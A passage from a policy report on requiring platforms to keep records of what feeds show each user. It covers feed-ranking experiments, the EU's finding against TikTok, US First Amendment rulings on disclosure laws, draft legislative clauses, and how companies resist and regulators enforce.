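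In a 2024 study, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to separate the effect of YouTube's recommendations from viewers' own choices. They gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people. Some accounts then watched whatever the real person had watched next, while others only followed YouTube's recommendations. For people who watched a lot of highly partisan videos, the accounts that followed the recommendations ended up with less partisan material than the person did, so these viewers had evidently sought out much of it themselves. The study covered political videos, and a feed of dieting videos might work differently, but researchers could use the same method on it if they had records of what children were shown. They would then know which videos each child had skipped as well as which she had watched.

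Thorburn and colleagues argue that outsiders should be able to run experiments on the platforms, using randomly chosen groups of users. Regulators could then learn whether a feed does harm before they restrict it, and which alternative would do less harm. They could also set standards for results, such as an acceptable effect on teenagers' sleep, and let engineers decide how to meet them.

Researchers who cannot run such experiments must use weaker substitutes. They can build an imitation app, but people may behave differently on an app without their friends. They can also look for natural experiments in past data, but this works only when the data happen to have the right structure for the question. Thorburn and colleagues conclude that access to data alone is "not very helpful" for understanding causes. That seems too strong for exposure records, because experimenters also need to know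 what each group saw.

Large platforms run hundreds of experiments a week and rarely publish the results. Thorburn and colleagues think researchers could probably use Article 40 of the Digital Services Act to obtain the results of past experiments, but not to demand new ones. The rules also let auditors run experiments as part of their tests in the annual audits. But if companies must hand over every result, they may stop running experiments that could embarrass them. Thorburn and colleagues would therefore let outsiders start some experiments, though American courts might treat this as interference with platforms' speech.

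### Experiments on feed ranking

The largest published experiments took place during the 2020 US election, when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics. The table includes two of them and two later experiments that researchers ran on X without the platform's involvement.

| Experiment | Users | Length | Change to the feed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
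| Guess and colleagues, 2023 | 23,391 on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram | 3 months | Chronological order | No significant change in polarisation or political knowledge |
| Nyhan and colleagues, 2023 | 23,377 on Facebook | 3 months | About a third less from like-minded sources | No measurable change in eight attitudes |
| Piccardi and colleagues, 2025 | 1,256 on X | 10 days | More or less partisan hostility | About 2 points on a 100-point scale |
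| Gauthier and colleagues, 2026 | 4,965 on X | 7 weeks | Algorithmic or chronological feed | More conservative views among those who began using the algorithm |

In the chronological experiment, people spent much less time on the apps and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Yet their attitudes did not measurably change. A regulator with only the exposure records would have seen a large shift in what people saw and might have assumed it changed their minds.

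These results have been influential, and R Street relies on some of them to argue against regulation. But Meta's staff ran the experiments and handled the raw data. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election that reduced the misinformation the comparison group saw. The experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm. If Facebook had recorded the system version with each impression, outsiders could have seen this straight away.

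Piccardi and colleagues did not need X's permission for their experiment because they used a browser extension. As each participant loaded X during the 2024 presidential campaign, a language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and up for others. Those who saw fewer of them felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The researchers compare this change to roughly three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. They measured the effect after only ten days, and nobody knows how long it lasts. The extension worked only on computers.

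Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed, using the setting X provides for switching between them. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed made people nearly 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, but switching the other way did not make people less conservative. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after leaving it.

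This makes the record harder to interpret. After someone switches to the chronological feed, the source field would correctly show that the activists' posts came from accounts she had chosen to follow. An investigator might conclude that the algorithm played no part in her seeing them. To detect its influence, the investigator would need records from the months when she first came across those accounts, which is another reason to keep some records for longer than a few months.

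All four experiments concerned the politics of American adults, so they cannot settle how feeds affect children who watch dieting videos. But platforms can run such an experiment on young people, and TikTok may have done so. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal TikTok review that Bloomberg obtained. TikTok had changed its design to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld the changes from a control group of about 10% of its users. One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after receiving a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His case is a strong argument against withholding a safety measure from children to gather evidence. With the control group, TikTok could also compare what the two groups received and find out how well its safeguards worked.

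### The finding against TikTok as a test case

The European Commission's case against TikTok now includes the question of how well those safeguards work. Commission officials called the preliminary finding of November 2026 the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommender system. The finding concerns the harm that "rabbit holes" can do to vulnerable adults as well as minors, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*.

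The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok's algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) reports allegations that TikTok's efforts to diversify the feed do not sufficiently reduce how often users get similar videos, and that pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change what the feed recommends. The algorithm also allegedly gives more weight to watch time than to users' stated wish to see less of something. Ströbele Romero's *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson listed the possible consequences as stress, sadness, anxiety, low self-esteem and worse eating disorders.

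Martin reports that officials obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, including trends such as "SkinnyTok", because their case concerns repetition, not the removal of content. They also tested the feed, using methods they keep secret so that platforms cannot prepare for them. One official said they had not needed the exact algorithm.

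In Martin's account, officials did not say whether the internal data included records of what real users were shown. The 20,000 videos the Commission's experts examined may be enough to judge what such videos contain, but they cannot show how many teenagers received hundreds of them. The 347 volunteers who donated their TikTok histories to Zannettou and colleagues had received an average of about 26,500 videos each, more than the experts examined in total.

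The Commission may not need that information to win. Under the Digital Services Act, it has to show that TikTok assessed the risk badly or had inadequate safeguards, not that the feed made a particular person ill. Tests with artificial accounts can be good evidence of how the software responds when somebody presses "not interested", though they cannot show how many people are affected.

TikTok's own report is useful to the Commission. Isola notes that TikTok rated the risk as medium after its safeguards, partly because of how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard against repetition, which it calls dispersion, deals with videos that do not break the rules, so the number of removals is no evidence that dispersion works. TikTok also does not say in the report how much repetition it tolerates.

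TikTok called the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see, in a statement quoted by The Express Tribune's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). The company can now inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the law sets no deadline for a decision. Outsiders have little basis for deciding who is right until the evidence is public.

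Exposure records would allow a direct test of TikTok's claim about user control. Suppose 10,000 teenagers pressed "not interested" on a dieting video in March. Dieting videos made up 12% of their feeds in the week before, 5% in the week after, and 11% a month later. TikTok might reply that the teenagers had become interested again. The records would help test that reply, because they list the largest influences on each video's score. If predicted viewing time was the main reason for most of the later videos, the system was giving more weight to how long the teenagers watched than to what they had asked for, as the Commission alleges.

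The records could also show whether the Commission's remedy works. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want and to stop using viewing time as a signal. This might not be enough, since Le and colleagues steered TikTok's feed partly by liking videos, and likes would presumably still count. TikTok could introduce the change for a randomly chosen half of its users three months before the rest. The exposure records would show whether long runs of dieting videos became rarer in that half, and a survey of teenagers in both halves could show whether those who got the change early felt better.

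## Drafting the duty to survive a court challenge

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A platform that had to keep records of what it showed each user would probably argue in court that the law forced it to describe its editorial choices to officials who might punish it for them. US courts have accepted similar arguments against several disclosure laws since 2019, so the legal risk is greater in the United States than in Europe.

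### How US courts test a disclosure law

The result often depends on which test a judge applies.

| Test | When courts usually apply it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Zauderer | The law requires factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech | The rule reasonably serves a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law affects speech, whatever the speech is about | The aim is important, and the law burdens little more speech than it needs to |
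| Strict scrutiny | The law depends on what the speech says | The aim is compelling, and no less restrictive law would achieve it |

Governments usually lose under strict scrutiny. The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio required lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" to warn clients that they might still owe court costs if they lost. The Supreme Court accepted this rule because an advertiser has little First Amendment interest in withholding plain facts about its own offer.

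Courts first ask whether speech does more than propose a sale. They then consider whether it is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. An exposure record is not an advertisement, so a state would have to argue that the record describes the platform's product as an ingredients list describes food.

A judge could also decide that none of these tests applies, because the law regulates business records instead of speech. Shops have to keep receipts for the tax authorities, and this is not generally considered compelled speech. The platform would answer that its records, unlike receipts, are about speech.

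### Rulings against disclosure laws

California's AB 587 required social media companies to report to the state twice a year on their content rules. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog that quotes the ruling on the law, the reports had to cover whether and how a company defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and how much content it had flagged under each heading. A trial judge applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law. According to a commentary from AEI, the think tank to which Harper belongs, that was a mistake because *Zauderer* was about lawyers' misleading advertisements.

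The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, agreed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) that the lenient test did not fit. It held that the reports were not commercial speech and that the reporting requirement was content-based, so the requirement had to pass strict scrutiny and would probably fail. To fill in the form, X would have had to tell the public what it considered racist or extremist, which people disagree about.

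A law on exposure records should therefore not make platforms sort what they showed into categories such as "misinformation". The model clause avoids this because the platform records that it sent a video at 21:14, and a researcher decides later whether the video was about self-harm. The Ninth Circuit suggested that California might have required platforms to provide a sample of removed posts without giving reasons for the removals, which is fairly close to an exposure record. But Goldman objects in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* that the court admitted its suggested alternatives might be unconstitutional too.

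In another 2024 case, the Ninth Circuit considered California's design code for children's online services, which required companies to report on how their products might harm children. The court found that this duty fell "well short" of passing strict scrutiny, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which had filed a brief against parts of the code. An American version of the EU's risk assessments would probably meet the same objection, since each company would have to give an opinion on how harmful it is.

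A court can block a requirement to publish even a simple number. A 2024 California law, SB 976, restricts personalised feeds for minors whose parents have not consented. It also required companies to publish each year how many minors used their services and how many had parental consent. California argued that these were uncontroversial facts. *Order Granting in Part & Den. in Part Mot. for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, held that the disclosures were not commercial speech, so *Zauderer* did not apply. The judge saw no reason why publishing the number would reduce children's use of social media, according to a passage quoted in California Insider's *Federal Court Partially Blocks California Law Tackling Minors Social Media Addiction*. He blocked the requirement, and California did not appeal.

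This is the most worrying of the rulings for exposure records, because a count of users contains no opinion. But the judge objected that the disclosure did not serve the law's aim of reducing addiction. If legislators say that exposure records will improve teenagers' mental health, they invite the same objection. They would do better to state an aim that the records serve directly, such as finding out what platforms show children and whether companies describe their feeds truthfully.

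Maryland's 2018 law on online political advertising came closer to a duty to keep records. It covered newspapers' websites as well as social media. They had to publish who bought each advertisement, who controlled the buyer and how much the buyer paid, keep this online for at least a year, and give records to the state on request. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the law was probably unconstitutional as applied to the newspapers that sued. The law singled out political speech and did not clearly limit the state's power to inspect.

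The Fourth Circuit declined to rule on social media companies. A trial court in Washington State has rejected Meta's First Amendment challenge to a similar law there. In *McConnell v. FEC* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld a requirement that broadcasters keep records of requests for political airtime, although courts allow more regulation of broadcasters than of newspapers. A drafter can reduce the risk by covering every item in a feed, not just political ones, and by listing the purposes for which officials may look at the records.

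### Whether a feed is speech

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws from Florida and Texas that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts and required them to explain some of these decisions to users. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, had challenged both laws in their entirety. The Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. Most of the justices still agreed that a platform expresses itself when it compiles other people's posts according to its own content rules, much as a newspaper editor does. They did not decide whether the same is true when an algorithm responds only to users' behaviour.

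*Moody* also helps supporters of disclosure. Citing *Zauderer*, the Court told the lower courts to ask whether the required explanations unduly burdened expression. But Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that the Court should reconsider *Zauderer*.

The litigation over SB 976 may answer the question that *Moody* left open. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Ryan Nelson (2025) wrote for the Ninth Circuit that an algorithm is more likely to be expressive the more it carries out human editorial directions, and probably is not expressive if it merely gives people what they appear to want. Because each platform's algorithm is different, NetChoice could not argue the point on its members' behalf, so Google, Meta and TikTok had to sue for themselves.

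On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the limits on feeds (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). He distinguished the companies' written rules, which express human judgments about matters such as hate speech, from software that predicts what a user will like or watch. He reasoned that YouTube can show someone cat videos without anyone in its boardroom thinking that cats are good. He called such a feed a "mirror" of the user's own interests. He also noted that a company's rules may condemn content that encourages self-harm while its recommender system promotes it.

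The companies appealed. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that Davila refused to suspend the limits during the appeal. On September 10 the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to block the limits, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026). MediaPost's *Watchdogs, Experts* (2026) describes a supporting brief in which law professors, including the dean of Berkeley's law school, argue that the First Amendment protects judgments about how messages fit together.

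*California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) reports that the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other organisations told the court that the law also violates teenagers' own right to receive recommended posts. Davila had rejected a similar argument because teenagers can still search for whatever they want. In the 2024 order, he compared feeds to libraries, whose books remain accessible even if no librarian recommends them. California filed its response on October 6, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026), and the Ninth Circuit had apparently not ruled by early December.

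Neither outcome would settle whether a state can require exposure records. If the platforms win, a record of their feeds would be a record of editorial decisions, but the platforms had already revealed those decisions to each user by showing the posts. If California wins, the platforms will find it harder to argue that the record exposes an editorial process, but they can still object to compelled disclosure. Davila doubted that all personalised feeds were expressive, yet in the same order he blocked the requirement to disclose a yearly count of minors.

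### The case against the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act

The Harvard Law Review's comment on the 2023 version of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, *U.S. Senate Introduces Mandatory Reporting and Disclosure Law for Social Media Platforms*, argues that the bill would probably violate the First Amendment, partly by making platforms publish information about advertisements, widely seen posts and ranking systems. The comment concedes that these duties apply whatever the posts say, so courts might review them less strictly than Maryland's law. But it considers a platform's operations inherently editorial, and so treats even facts about them as what Keller calls "speech about speech".

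The comment also warns that the government would decide who counted as a researcher and what counted as a research project, and that no court could review its decision on whether a project qualified. Officials could not demand the researchers' data, but researchers could volunteer it. A government could therefore approve a friendly group's project, learn from the group which posts a platform was promoting, and press the company to remove them. The comment instead favors having companies develop shared standards with the government's encouragement, as the film industry did with age ratings.

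In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) reaches a similar view of the law but regrets it. Mei argues that since the 1970s the Supreme Court has moved from protecting the circulation of information to protecting editors' control over it. Courts can therefore easily treat a duty to disclose recommendation practices as compelled speech. Mei thinks this shift has made the First Amendment an obstacle to the democratic purposes it was meant to serve.

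Supporters of exposure records can reply that a neutral record of outputs does not compel a company to express an opinion. X would only have to list which posts it sent to which account and when, not define extremism or say whether its feed harms anyone. This answers the main objection in *X Corp. v. Bonta* and should help a state avoid strict scrutiny. But US courts generally treat facts as speech too, as the ruling on the count of minors shows, so a state would still have to justify the duty.

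The justification for the duty matters a great deal. The comment supports its objections by quoting *Herbert v. Lando*, a 1979 Supreme Court opinion which said that no law may open up the editorial process merely to satisfy curiosity. But in that case the Court let a former army officer question television journalists about their editorial decisions because he needed the evidence for a libel suit. A family suing over a child's death has a similar need. The comment's alternative also looks weak here, since Social Science One depended on companies' cooperation and got late and faulty data.

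### Keeping the record, giving it to the user, giving it to the state

The comment's objections have little force against a duty only to keep the record, because no official sees the data and the platform discloses nothing. A company could still argue that writing the record is itself compelled speech, since the Supreme Court said in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating information is speech. That argument would be weak for fields the platform already logs but stronger for new ones, such as the three largest influences on each item's score. A judge might also ask why the state needs everyone's history kept for 18 months, so a shorter period would make the law easier to defend, as it would in Europe.

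Giving users their own record raises only slightly more risk. The platform would be telling users what it had already shown them, and about twenty states already give people some right of access to their data without courts having struck it down. In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, considered a Florida law that made platforms tell users, on request, how many people had been shown their posts, and give banned users 60 days' access to their own data. The court thought both rules were probably constitutional. It blocked a duty to send a "thorough rationale" for each removed post, because the burden would discourage platforms from moderating content. The Supreme Court vacated this judgment in *Moody*, so other courts need not follow it, but it suggests that users' copies should contain facts and numbers, not written explanations.

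Giving the record to the state is by far the riskiest version, and keeping the record neutral does little to reduce the risk. Suppose a platform recommends a video mocking the state's governor to 5 million people. The record would include no comment on the video, but the governor's attorney general could still open an investigation into the platform's "addictive design". In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech the officials dislike, but the platform would have to prove that the investigation was a pretext.

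Government access to company records is not always unlawful. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected a First Amendment challenge to a rule that makes investment managers report their holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Exposure records, unlike those reports, show what people read and watch, so a US regulator should be able to search them only to check facts that do not depend on anyone's viewpoint. It could test whether the app kept the chronological feed on after a user chose it, or showed fewer dieting videos after a user pressed "not interested". Researchers not chosen by officials could study more contested subjects, such as vaccine claims.

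### Trade secrets

Platforms will also argue that the record contains trade secrets. In US law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. TikTok would struggle to claim this for a video it sent to a million phones. It has a better argument for the fields that describe its software: the source of each candidate video, the influences on its score and the system version. This is because a competitor with millions of rows might work out roughly how much TikTok values watch time compared with likes.

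Legislators often guard against trade-secret challenges by exempting trade secrets altogether, which can leave very little of the law in force. H.R. 6253 does so through a rule of construction, which is an instruction to courts on how to read the bill. But the bill would make platforms tell minors facts that a company would call trade secrets, such as what a system optimises. A company could tell a 14-year-old that it considers "a range of signals" and claim that the bill protects the rest. An exception for "confidential business information" would be wider still, since almost everything inside a company is confidential.

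Ignoring trade secrets would also be risky, because they can be property, and the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients, which the state could publish. A federal appeals court struck the law down in 2002 because it would have destroyed the value of secret recipes without compensation. But in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker had no claim to compensation for data it submitted after the law gave notice that the government might disclose them. A law on exposure records should therefore state from the start who will see each field, and keep the fields about ranking out of public tables.

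Someone other than the company should decide whether a trade secret is genuine. The EU's Court of Justice took this approach in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a data protection authority or court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to an explanation.

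### Challenges to the Digital Services Act

Companies in Europe mostly invoke their freedom to conduct a business and the confidentiality of their information, and courts ask whether the law interferes with these more than its aims justify. The companies have no equivalent of the American case law on compelled speech.

In 2023 Amazon challenged its designation as a very large online platform under the EU's Digital Services Act. It also asked the General Court to suspend its duty to keep a public repository of advertisements, which it said would reveal confidential information about its advertising business. The court's president granted the suspension that September. The vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed that decision in March 2024. He accepted that Amazon might suffer serious harm, but thought a suspension could leave the public exposed for years to the risks the Act was meant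 to reduce. In November 2025 the General Court dismissed Amazon's whole case. It agreed that the Act's duties interfered with Amazon's freedom to conduct a business, but found the interference justified because platforms of that size can create risks for society. Amazon said it would appeal.

Zalando lost a similar case in September 2025, partly because it lacked data on what its users had seen. It sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and argued that only people who had seen the other sellers' listings should count towards the threshold of 45 million users. It could not identify those people among its more than 83 million users, so the General Court let the European Commission count all of them.

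The same month, Meta and TikTok won a dispute over the yearly fees they pay for supervision. The General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The delegated regulation mentions exposure histories only in its preamble, so EU legislators who want platforms to keep them should put the duty and its main data fields in the law itself. The Court of Justice's rulings on data retention are probably a greater threat to such a duty than any of Amazon's arguments.

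### Clauses for the courts

The model clause could continue as follows:

18. A platform must record what it sent, when and to which account. This law does not require it to classify, explain or defend any item.
19. The regulator may search the records only to check that they are accurate, that the platform followed users' settings and that its public statements about its feeds are true. Officials may not use the records to press a platform to show more or less of any opinion.
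20. Researchers, and the body that holds the sample, may not give records to officials without a court order.
21. A platform may not treat an item, its time or its position as a trade secret. It may ask the regulator to withhold a field about ranking, and must show the regulator that field. Either side may take the decision to court.
22. If a court strikes down one paragraph, the others remain in force.

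Paragraph 19 narrows the regulator's power in paragraph 8, which refers only to "the platform's conduct". A European legislature might prefer the broader wording, since its regulators also have to judge whether a platform has reduced risks to children. The narrower wording would significantly limit an American regulator. If researchers found that a feed was steering 14-year-olds to self-harm videos, the regulator could act on their published results but could not search the records for such videos itself.

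Paragraph 9, which makes platforms publish their most-shown items every day, is the most likely to need the protection of paragraph 22. It compels speech to the whole public, as California's yearly count did. The state could argue that daily figures directly serve the aim of showing people what platforms promote. If a court rejected that argument and struck down paragraph 9, platforms would still have to keep the records, and users and researchers could still obtain them.

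## Passing and enforcing the law against company resistance

Even if a platform cannot defeat a transparency law in court, it can lobby against the law before it passes, cut off researchers' other sources of data, or comply as narrowly as possible. Companies have already done all three in response to rules much weaker than a requirement to record what each user was shown.

### Forms of resistance

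Companies start lobbying before a law is passed. In 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, calculated that the technology industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU institutions, a third more than in 2023. Meta alone declared €10 million, and it reported spending $24.4 million on federal lobbying in the United States in 2024. These totals include lobbying on other laws, so the amount spent fighting transparency is unknown.

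A company that has accepted a duty may lobby for its competitors to be held to it too. In late August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 48 states and to change its settings to protect children. It then bought newspaper advertisements pressing its competitors to do the same, according to Tahir (2026), in *Fears About Kids' Online Safety Unite Democrats and Republicans*. A platform that had to keep exposure records would have a similar reason to want its rivals to keep them.

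Companies have also closed the tools that outsiders relied on. Until 2023, Twitter let approved academics collect up to 10 million posts a month for free. It then ended free access and charged $42,000 a month for large-scale access. Later that year the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers for Reuters, and they reported 30 cancelled projects and 47 stalled ones. Meta shut CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, although more than a hundred organisations had asked it to wait until January.

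Some researchers have faced legal threats. AlgorithmWatch, a research group in Berlin, collected Instagram feeds from 1,500 volunteers through a browser add-on. It ended the project in 2021 after Facebook said the add-on broke the company's terms and, by the group's account, threatened "more formal engagement". Facebook denied threatening to sue. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had collected posts automatically for reports on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and wrote that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed.

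Narrow compliance is harder to recognise because each restriction can look like ordinary caution. The Digital Services Act entitles researchers to data that anyone can see on a platform. According to Digital Watch Observatory's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the European Commission found that X limited who could apply for this data, processed applications slowly, set tight quotas, forbade researchers to collect the data themselves, read "systemic risk" narrowly and had few staff to handle requests.

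The US government has also put pressure on the EU. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs against countries whose digital rules and fines burden American companies. When the Commission fined X that December, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it an attack on the American people. On December 23 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who championed the Act, and Imran Ahmed, who runs the group X had sued. X's owner, Elon Musk, closed the Commission's advertising account, although the Commission had stopped paying for ads on X two years earlier, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*.

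It is difficult to tell how much this pressure has achieved. Jóźwiak (2025) suggested in *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* that trade talks and the war in Ukraine had helped to slow the Commission down. Nine days later, the Commission fined X. It has since imposed two larger fines, both on Chinese marketplaces. That would fit political caution, but the Commission also had physical products to test in those cases.

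### Which of the companies' reasons hold

Companies rarely say that they want to avoid scrutiny. They usually cite privacy, spam, security, poor data or cost.

Privacy is a good reason to restrict access to exposure records, because they can reveal a person's illnesses and politics. But it is a weak argument against letting a volunteer share her own feed through an add-on that removes other people's private posts, and it does not apply to CrowdTangle, which mostly covered public pages.

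Musk said that "bot scammers & opinion manipulators" were abusing Twitter's free interface, and spammers did use it. But academics had to apply by name and describe their projects, so Twitter could have closed anonymous access and kept academic access.

Security is a fair reason to hide the exact weights in a ranking system, since spammers who knew them could design posts to score well. It is a much weaker reason to hide a list of posts that users have already seen. The regulator could withhold from the public the few fields that would help spammers, such as the largest influences on each score.

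Meta's reason for closing CrowdTangle was partly right. The tool counted reactions, not views, so a post that provoked thousands of angry comments could look more widely seen than it was. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes view counts, but researchers have to apply for access and journalists at commercial news organisations cannot get it. CrowdTangle's lack of view counts is a good argument for publishing exposure figures, but it does not justify taking away a tool that reporters were using.

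Cost is a weak objection for the largest companies. For a platform with 200 million users, storing exposure records would cost about $2.4 million a year. Even if engineering and security cost twenty times that, the total would be about $50 million a year. Small companies have a better case, so the heaviest duties should apply only above a certain size.

### The case against X

The first fine under the Digital Services Act, against X, shows how long enforcement takes when a company resists. The Commission designated X as a very large online platform on April 25, 2023, and the duties for such platforms began four months later. The Commission sent X its first request for information on October 12.

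The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act on December 18, 2023, and told X its preliminary findings on July 12, 2024. It fined X €120 million almost 17 months later, on December 5, 2025. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) reports that the Commission found three breaches: X sold "verified" checkmarks without verifying anyone, its advertising repository contained incorrect information and was hard to use, and it obstructed researchers who wanted public data.

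X then had 90 working days to propose how it would fix the repository and researchers' access. Meanwhile, its parent company took the Commission to the EU's General Court. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises the company's eight arguments. In two of them, the company argues that the Commission read the rules on repositories and researchers too broadly. It also argues that the Commission hid evidence from it, ignored how new the rules were, and wrongly treated Musk and several of his companies as one business. The last argument could affect later cases, because the maximum fine depends on the turnover of whoever counts as the platform's provider.

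On June 15, 2026, the European Board for Digital Services, in which national regulators sit, judged X's plan insufficient as a whole, mainly because the arrangements for the audit were weak. The Commission accepted the plan a month later after clarifying several points, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X promised better search and automated access for its repository. It also promised researchers free public data, faster decisions on their applications and an end to the contractual ban on automatic collection. X has six months to carry out the plan, followed by an outside audit.

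The case took 31 months from the opening of proceedings to the accepted plan. If X meets its January 2027 deadline, nearly four years will have passed since Twitter withdrew its free research access. The Commission was also enforcing fairly simple duties, because anyone could test whether the repository worked, and the data in dispute was already public.

### Other outcomes

The European Commission publishes the dates of its enforcement steps, so they can be compared with those in other cases. "So far" means up to early December 2026.

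| Case | Opened | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching | April 2024 | TikTok withdrew the rewards in the EU and made this binding | 3 months |
| TikTok's advertising repository | February 2024 | Binding commitments, December 2025 | 21 months |
| Temu, illegal products | October 2024 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | 19 months |
| AliExpress, illegal products | March 2024 | Commitments, June 2025, then a €550 million fine, July 2026 | 28 months |
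| TikTok's feed and addictive design | February 2024 | Preliminary findings only | 33 months so far |
| Facebook and Instagram, several issues | April and May 2024 | Preliminary findings only | 31 months so far |

The Commission moved fastest on TikTok Lite, where it threatened to suspend the rewards while it investigated. It has finished none of the cases about the harm that personalised feeds may do. One reason may be that feeds are harder to test than products sold on a marketplace. In the Temu case, mystery shoppers bought chargers, many of which failed basic safety tests, as Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* describes. Investigators cannot buy a sample of the feeds that teenagers received last March, but exposure records would give them something comparable.

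The AliExpress case shows the risk of settling with a company. In June 2025 AliExpress made binding commitments that resolved the Commission's concerns about its recommender systems, advertising and tracing of sellers. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission later found that the commitments lacked measurable targets and outside checks. It fined the company over illegal products, partly because AliExpress had not properly considered how its recommendation tools could make them more visible. AliExpress plans to appeal (Oelofse, 2026, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*).

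On December 3, 2026, the Commission added a preliminary finding that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had produced billions of impressions in the EU, and that the risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly assessments (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). The Commission can cite impressions probably because platforms count them to bill advertisers. Regulators cannot rely on platforms having such a count for ordinary posts.

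### Regulators' staff, money and delays

The Commission pays for this supervision with a yearly fee on the platforms. According to Euronews (2025), the fees came to about €58 million for 25 designated services, an average of about €2.3 million each, and the Commission hired 51 people for the work in 2024. The industry's declared spending on EU lobbying is more than two and a half times the fee income. Meta, TikTok and Google brought five lawsuits over the fees, including the ones Meta and TikTok won in September 2025.

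The fee is also poorly designed because the Act caps it at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, so a large platform that makes a loss pays nothing, however much work it creates for regulators.

National regulators were slow to start. Every member state had to appoint one by February 17, 2024, but the Netherlands, where Snapchat, AliExpress and Booking.com have their EU bases, did not give its regulator powers until February 4, 2025. In May 2025 the Commission took five countries to the Court of Justice for similar delays, including Cyprus and Czechia, where the largest pornography sites are based. Researchers who wanted data from those sites needed the national regulator's approval.

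The rules can also stay vague for years. In November 2026 the European Board for Digital Services (2026) welcomed the Commission's promise to draft guidelines on the structure of advertising repositories, more than three years after the largest platforms first had to run them. This is another reason to list the fields of an exposure record in the law itself.

An American regulator would have similar problems. The Federal Trade Commission, which covers most of the US economy, had about 1,300 staff and a budget of $426 million in 2024. Congress would need to give it money and engineers along with any new duty.

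### The split in Congress

The US social media bills that have advanced furthest in Congress concern children, and the House and Senate have not agreed on them. The Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024 and then stalled in the House, where Republicans rewrote it at least three times, according to The Washington Times (2026). Partly because they expected lawsuits, they removed its "duty of care", which would have required platforms to take reasonable steps to reduce specific harms to minors.

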